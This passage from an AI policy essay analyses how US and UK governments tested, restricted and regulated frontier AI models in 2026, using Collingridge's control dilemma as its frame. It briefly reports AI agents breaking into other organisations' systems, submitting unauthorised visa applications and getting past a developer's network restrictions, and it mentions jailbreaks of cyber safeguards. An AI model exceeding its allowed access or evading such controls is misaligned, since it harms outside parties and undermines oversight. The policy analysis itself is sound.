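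Officials may have had evidence they did not share. A narrow jailbreak can also be an early sign of a broader one, and a weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. But if Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, it was weak grounds for withdrawing a product many people relied on.

The government did have better information. Anthropic wrote that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful cyber abilities. Chris Fall, who led CAISI, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it only days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that these tests had little influence on the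 decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access began to return the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the department to work with the company. The commitments may have made Fable 5 safer, and they could also have given both sides a way to end the dispute without either admitting a mistake.

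The episode complicates the idea that a higher q is always better. The worked example assumed that the government acts only after an alarm. Suppose instead that it imposes the rule half the time, whatever the test finds. Its expected loss is halfway between the 20 it would suffer with no rule and the 26 with one:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 26 = 23

It would do better never to act. A government that acts on half of its alarms, and never without one, has an expected loss of 14.9 (20 − 0.5 × 10.2). Willingness to act reduces the loss only if the government bases its decision on the evidence.

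Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a process, the Commerce Department would have had to state its evidence and could not easily have left out CAISI's results.

A sudden suspension could also affect what companies are willing to show officials. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider its effect on industry compliance. A developer that shares a model voluntarily may fear giving officials grounds to ban it. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. That reason may have outweighed the fear that summer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the White House in late July to discuss the voluntary tests and his company's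 next models, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

### The August framework and the September accord

The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready on time, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework was meant to set the terms for government access, including rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders.

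The Next Web argued that secret tests, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview amount to a gate in practice, whatever they are called in the order. Developers can still legally refuse to take part, but they knew by August that the Commerce Department could cut off a model within hours, so refusing carried a risk not mentioned in the order. The voluntary review therefore probably had more force than its wording suggests. Companies that thought officials had treated them unfairly also had no published rules to rely on.

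On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told officials to call AI "Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked. The companies also agreed to work with independent external auditors and to set up an independent committee to oversee the internal teams.

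The promise to monitor models during training is a real addition, because the year's worst known incidents happened before release or away from public products. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. The companies hire the auditors, and the committee judges whether the companies have kept to the accord. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the White House said after a meeting with officials in early December that the companies had agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and it wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Until the committee has done some work, nobody can say whether the accord has changed how the companies operate.

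### What officials know and what the public knows

In June the US government was building new ways to test AI models but reportedly making less of its existing testing public. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the executive order was being put into effect. Gizmodo reported that the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

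No official has publicly confirmed the instruction, but other evidence is consistent with it. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the Associated Press found that they had stopped appearing by August. CAISI kept testing, so officials still received its findings.

In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd asked that CAISI be allowed to publish wherever possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised its published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and argued that researchers and businesses could use such findings to avoid unsafe products. He also supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together.

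Secrecy is justified for test questions and the details of working attacks. Officials can also use some findings without publishing them, for example by asking a software company to fix a flaw.

But the White House withheld much more than test questions. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. The administration still decided to show the framework only to participating companies. "Just because things are unclassified", an official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that this left policymakers, researchers and allied governments unsure how the review would work. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

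Public knowledge affects q because it makes inaction harder to hide. If the NSA's director designates a model and the government takes no action, legislators who don't know about the designation can't ask why. Secrecy also makes an unnecessary intervention harder to criticise. Outsiders had to judge the suspension of Fable 5 largely from Anthropic's description, because the government didn't publish its own evidence. Congress needs information most when it is trying to pass a law, and a secret test result can't persuade most of its members or their voters.

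### Britain's findings and who used them

AISI had far more money and staff than CAISI, and it published more. After three years of testing, Britain still had no law on frontier AI, though a Commons committee called for one in November 2026.

The conditions for legislating that the government set out in 2024 had become easier to meet. One was that ministers could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. That confidence became hard to sustain in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. The government responded the next month with more money for AISI and a proposed power to inspect AI companies and test their systems. These measures would help it learn more, but they don't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Britain was therefore still following an information-first strategy three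 years after adopting it.

AISI's findings had a more direct effect on developers. When companies release a new model, they publish a "system card" that describes its tests and safeguards. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. The findings had therefore reached people who could act on them. The cards don't prove that the companies fixed every vulnerability before launch, or that their own staff would have missed the ones AISI found. CAISI may also have found flaws that were too sensitive to list. In its May announcement, CAISI said that its agreements with developers led to "voluntary product improvements", but it gave no examples.

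When AISI reports a weak safeguard, the developer can strengthen it without any decision by a minister. It has good reason to, since a repair usually costs less than a public failure. It has much less reason to act on a finding that would mean delaying the launch for months or abandoning the model. Voluntary testing is therefore likely to produce many small improvements but rarely delay or stop a launch.

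AISI also has influence inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, whose December advice to organisations drew on AISI's results. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. Ministers were well placed to hear what the testers had found, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why there is no law.

### Would governments have acted without their own tests?

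Government testing and public events often pointed towards the same decision, so their effects are hard to separate. The table compares them for the main American decisions of 2026.

| Decision | Government testing beforehand | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations; AISI had tested Mythos Preview | Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos Preview could do |
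| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | CAISI and AISI had tested the models or their safeguards | A jailbreak that somebody showed to officials; rivalry among the president's advisers |
| Voluntary framework, August | The June order called for new tests | The deadline in the same order |
| White House Accord, September | No clear link | Breaches by AI agents over the summer; growing calls for regulation |
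| Study of a legal duty to report incidents, October | No clear link | The same breaches; visa applications submitted by Anthropic's agents |

Anthropic's announcement would probably have been enough to prompt some kind of executive order. Anthropic knew the model best, and giving up immediate sales by holding back a general release made its warning more credible. By May CAISI had tested many models, including some of the most advanced unreleased ones, without a comparable change in White House policy. That may be because no earlier model was as good at hacking, so the comparison is inconclusive.

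Government testing may also have made a difference. Officials might have dismissed a developer's claim that its product was dangerously powerful, because such a claim is also advertising. AISI had nothing to sell, and it had confirmed in April that Mythos Preview could carry out a long simulated attack by itself. It is unclear how much weight American officials gave this finding. But testing did shape the form of the order, which relies on the government being able to measure a model's cyber abilities. Officials could hardly have promised to do this within 60 days if nobody in government had done it before.

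Trump set the deadline for the August framework in June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Reuters reported that the framework was complete days after those disclosures. The incidents can't have prompted the framework, but they could have changed what officials wrote in the final weeks.

Incidents had more influence in October. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton explained the interest in mandatory reporting by citing an incident rather than a test by CAISI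 or the NSA. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

Comparing the two countries also suggests that the quality of testing was not decisive. Britain had the stronger testing institute but limited no models. The United States reportedly paid little attention to its weaker institute's results in June, yet took two models offline. The American government had jurisdiction over the companies and an export control law it could use immediately. Britain had neither, so an equally alarmed British minister could have done much less.

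If the Super Intelligence Force recommends a reporting duty and Trump accepts it, American developers would again have to report to the federal government, about two years after he revoked the Biden order that first required it. The new duty would be based on known incidents, whereas Biden's was based on the size of a training run.

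## Did the time spent learning make later control harder?

While governments spent three years collecting reports and testing models, the companies building those models grew very quickly. OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion in 2023, and by August 2026 press reports put its annualized revenue above $40 billion. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 100 million to about 1.2 billion. According to Collingridge's power problem, growth like this makes a technology slow and expensive to change.

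In the worked example, d stood for that difficulty: the extra loss when a rule arrives late and the models are harmful. Delay can also raise the cost of restricting something harmless, because more people have come to depend on it. Suppose that cost doubles from 30 to 60. If d is 20 and the government acts on half of its alarms, the test is worth:

0.5 × [0.14 × (90 − 20) − 0.08 × 60] = 2.5

Before the doubling it was worth 3.7. The government also needs stronger evidence to justify a late rule, because the chance of severe harm must now exceed about 46 per cent, up from 30 per cent. An alarm raises that chance to about 64 per cent, which still justifies acting, but by a smaller margin.

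### How AI became entrenched

Technologies become entrenched as they grow to depend on one another, because changing one then means changing many others (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). AI becomes entrenched through investment, its users and the firms that depend on it, political influence, and rivalry between states.

The investment is mostly in data centres, which share the features that made nuclear power hard to reverse, such as high cost and long construction times. A developer can replace a model, by contrast, within months. According to the Associated Press article *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, the AI build-out is driving much of America's economic growth. Based on the yearly gains it lists, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia were worth about 12 times as much in early November 2026 as at the start of 2023. Anyone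 whose pension follows the American stock market now has a stake in building data centres.

Many firms that don't build models also depend on them. When AI shares fell on 5 November, CoreWeave, which rents out chips, lost 9.8 per cent of its value, and GE Vernova, which helps power data centres, lost 7.5 per cent. A rule that slows frontier developers therefore also affects their suppliers and the customers who have built a model into their work.

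The industry has also become a large political donor. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation. It had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, a rival group that wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

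In June 2026 the two sides fought over the congressional candidacy of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Leading the Future contributed $8 million to defeating him, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) points out that a federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent has several chances to stop or weaken it. Money is therefore more effective at blocking a law than at passing one.

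Collingridge also thought that competition, including between states, made technologies harder to redirect. Genus and Stirling explain that competitors stop looking for alternatives and try to get ahead on the same path. But America's rivalry with China has not had a consistent effect. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Lau and colleagues report that by late November the leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Rivalry makes it easier to restrict American companies' sales abroad, but it also makes it harder to argue for slowing what they build at home.

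### Is a bigger industry harder to control?

Showing that control became harder would require evidence that the same rule would have cost more, or taken longer to impose, in 2026 than in 2023. Growth alone doesn't prove this, and revenue measures neither that cost nor that delay. A product with 1.2 billion users can also do more harm than one with 100 million, which strengthens the case for a rule.

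In environmental regulation, *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports, advocates of pollution controls tended to lose "the first round or two" and then win as the pollution grew and engineers showed that cleaner methods were affordable. The article counts this as success only if nature can recover from the damage done in the meantime. The comparison is reassuring about closed AI models but much less so about open ones, because nobody can recall published weights.

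Closed models are in one way easier to correct than cars, since a developer can change a model on its own servers for every customer at once. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a government could use this. But the Commerce Department restored access after 18 days, so the episode is weaker evidence of how long a government can keep a model off the market.

Some rules also became easier to pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but by the end of 2026 California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier developers. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Many of its requests concerned information, such as incident reports and prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls. But OpenAI also asked that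 models be required to pass evaluations of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) before deployment, which would be a binding limit.

OpenAI had also backed four bills in California, and the governor had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress can later adopt. Anthropic had drafted a federal bill.

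These requests warrant some skepticism. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and a large developer can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival. Brockman had personally given $25 million to Leading the Future but dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, which suggests that opinion inside the company was divided.

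OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions. These pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt training and survive, but weaker evidence that governments can control training, because OpenAI decided when to stop.

The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, still opposed binding limits and relied mainly on voluntary measures. It was also encouraging data centre construction. Days after the November elections, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

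### The November 2026 elections

The Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They also took six governorships from the Republicans, giving them 30. AI played a part, though it is hard to say how large. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area, but still voted Republican.

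Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. These measures limit buildings but don't require anyone to test a model, and a ban in Ohio has no effect on a model already running in another state. An August survey described in Talking Points Memo asked Americans to explain their views on data centres. Of those who answered, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, and only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. So the vote was a poor guide to what people wanted done about frontier models. But it did restrict data centres, the part of the industry that is hardest to reverse, in places where companies had not yet spent the money to build them.

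The election results also showed the limits of political spending. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". He later promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, but lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Leading the Future had a higher success rate, with 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress winning, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats. One of its main beneficiaries, Ben McAdams of Utah, called for "federal guardrails" after winning.

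Two days after the vote, the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4 per cent. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, puts the loss at $3 trillion and links it to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centres. The Associated Press also mentions high borrowing costs and warnings of a bubble, so the election was only part of the cause. Investors evidently thought governments could still stop construction, and the fall gave every new governor an idea of what a pause might cost.

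Congress will find it harder to act than the size of the Democratic majority suggests. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Some Republicans are interested. Nathaniel Moran, for example, co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety that has more than two dozen members. But until January 2029, a federal limit on frontier models will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

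### Would limits have worked in 2023?

The years spent learning made control harder only if governments could otherwise have imposed useful limits sooner. That is doubtful in the United States. Each party controlled one house of Congress in 2023, and SB 1047 failed the following year even in California, where Democrats held power. Leicht (2024) concludes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window ChatGPT opened, when politicians were willing to act, was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it".

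Leicht thinks that pushing for limits early can make later limits harder to pass. A rule against a future danger is easy to oppose because its burdens are immediate and its benefits come later, if at all. Campaigners have to describe the danger vividly to get attention, and if it doesn't appear, officials may disbelieve the next warning. He believes this happened with warnings about AI and pathogens, after evidence emerged that the existing risk was limited. A failed bill also leaves its opponents organised. Many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions, and Leicht expected them to be more effective next time.

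Leicht would have used the window to build, fund and protect the AI safety institutes, whose advice he expected to be influential once the risks were more concrete. Later events partly support him. The industry's opponents of regulation were better organised by 2026, as Bores discovered, and AI incidents that fell well short of catastrophe increased public concern, as Leicht had expected. But the institutes proved less influential than he hoped, at least in Washington, where CAISI's results reportedly had little effect on the decision to suspend Fable 5. He also concedes that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without earlier warnings.

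In Britain, by contrast, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants. Ministers could have set limits in 2023 or 2024 but chose to wait. The delay mattered less than it might seem, because most frontier developers were outside British jurisdiction.

A law written in 2023 might also have regulated the wrong thing. It would probably have set conditions on the public release of very large models, because most people were worried about that. Such a law would have missed the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes AI among technologies whose single name covers very different activities, which makes it easy to draw legal boundaries badly. For this reason, researchers easily got round clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

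A law might not have lasted either. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, but legislators can weaken statutes too. Stanciuc notes that by September 2026 the European Union had just agreed to cut back rules similar to those OpenAI was requesting.

If governments had required developers in 2023 to protect model weights from theft, the rule would probably still make sense, because it doesn't depend on how developers train their models or who uses them. The fairest criticism of the 2023 choice is that governments postponed all limits, including the few they already knew enough to set.

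### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge assumed that people deciding about a new technology would be ignorant of many of its effects, and he did not think better forecasting would solve his dilemma. He advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct. By the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply", and if the mistake does only small damage that they can repair quickly and at little expense. Collingridge regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open.

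Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce this advice to monitoring a technology and looking for errors. Collingridge also wanted to keep "control cost" low, by which he meant the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money. He also favoured keeping several technologies available and building systems from many small units rather than a few very large ones.

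Reporting and access helped governments discover mistakes, but did little to make them easier to correct. Biden's order required companies to report large computing clusters but put no conditions on building them. Officials could therefore learn where companies were making their least reversible investments, but the order gave them no power to influence those investments. A data centre cannot be undone as quickly as the order itself, which Trump revoked in a day.

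Developers had their own commercial reasons for keeping closed models easy to correct, but neither country's policy stopped them from publishing a model's weights. A government following Collingridge's advice could, for example, have required developers to offer a powerful model on their own servers for some months before publishing its weights. The software repairs that Trump's June 2026 order called for came closer to that advice, because they limit the damage if a government has misjudged a model.

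Croy doubts that the advice is practical. Flexibility costs money, and early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much is worth paying for. In 1908, for instance, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He argues that deciding how much to spend requires some ability to predict harm, which Collingridge had ruled out. He makes the more modest proposal that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

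If Croy is right, testing could have contributed more to Collingridge's remedy than it did, because it provides the kind of partial predictions he has in mind. For example, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which gave governments a rough idea of how much time they might gain from a delay in publishing weights. Neither Britain nor the United States had made such a delay a condition of release by December 2026.
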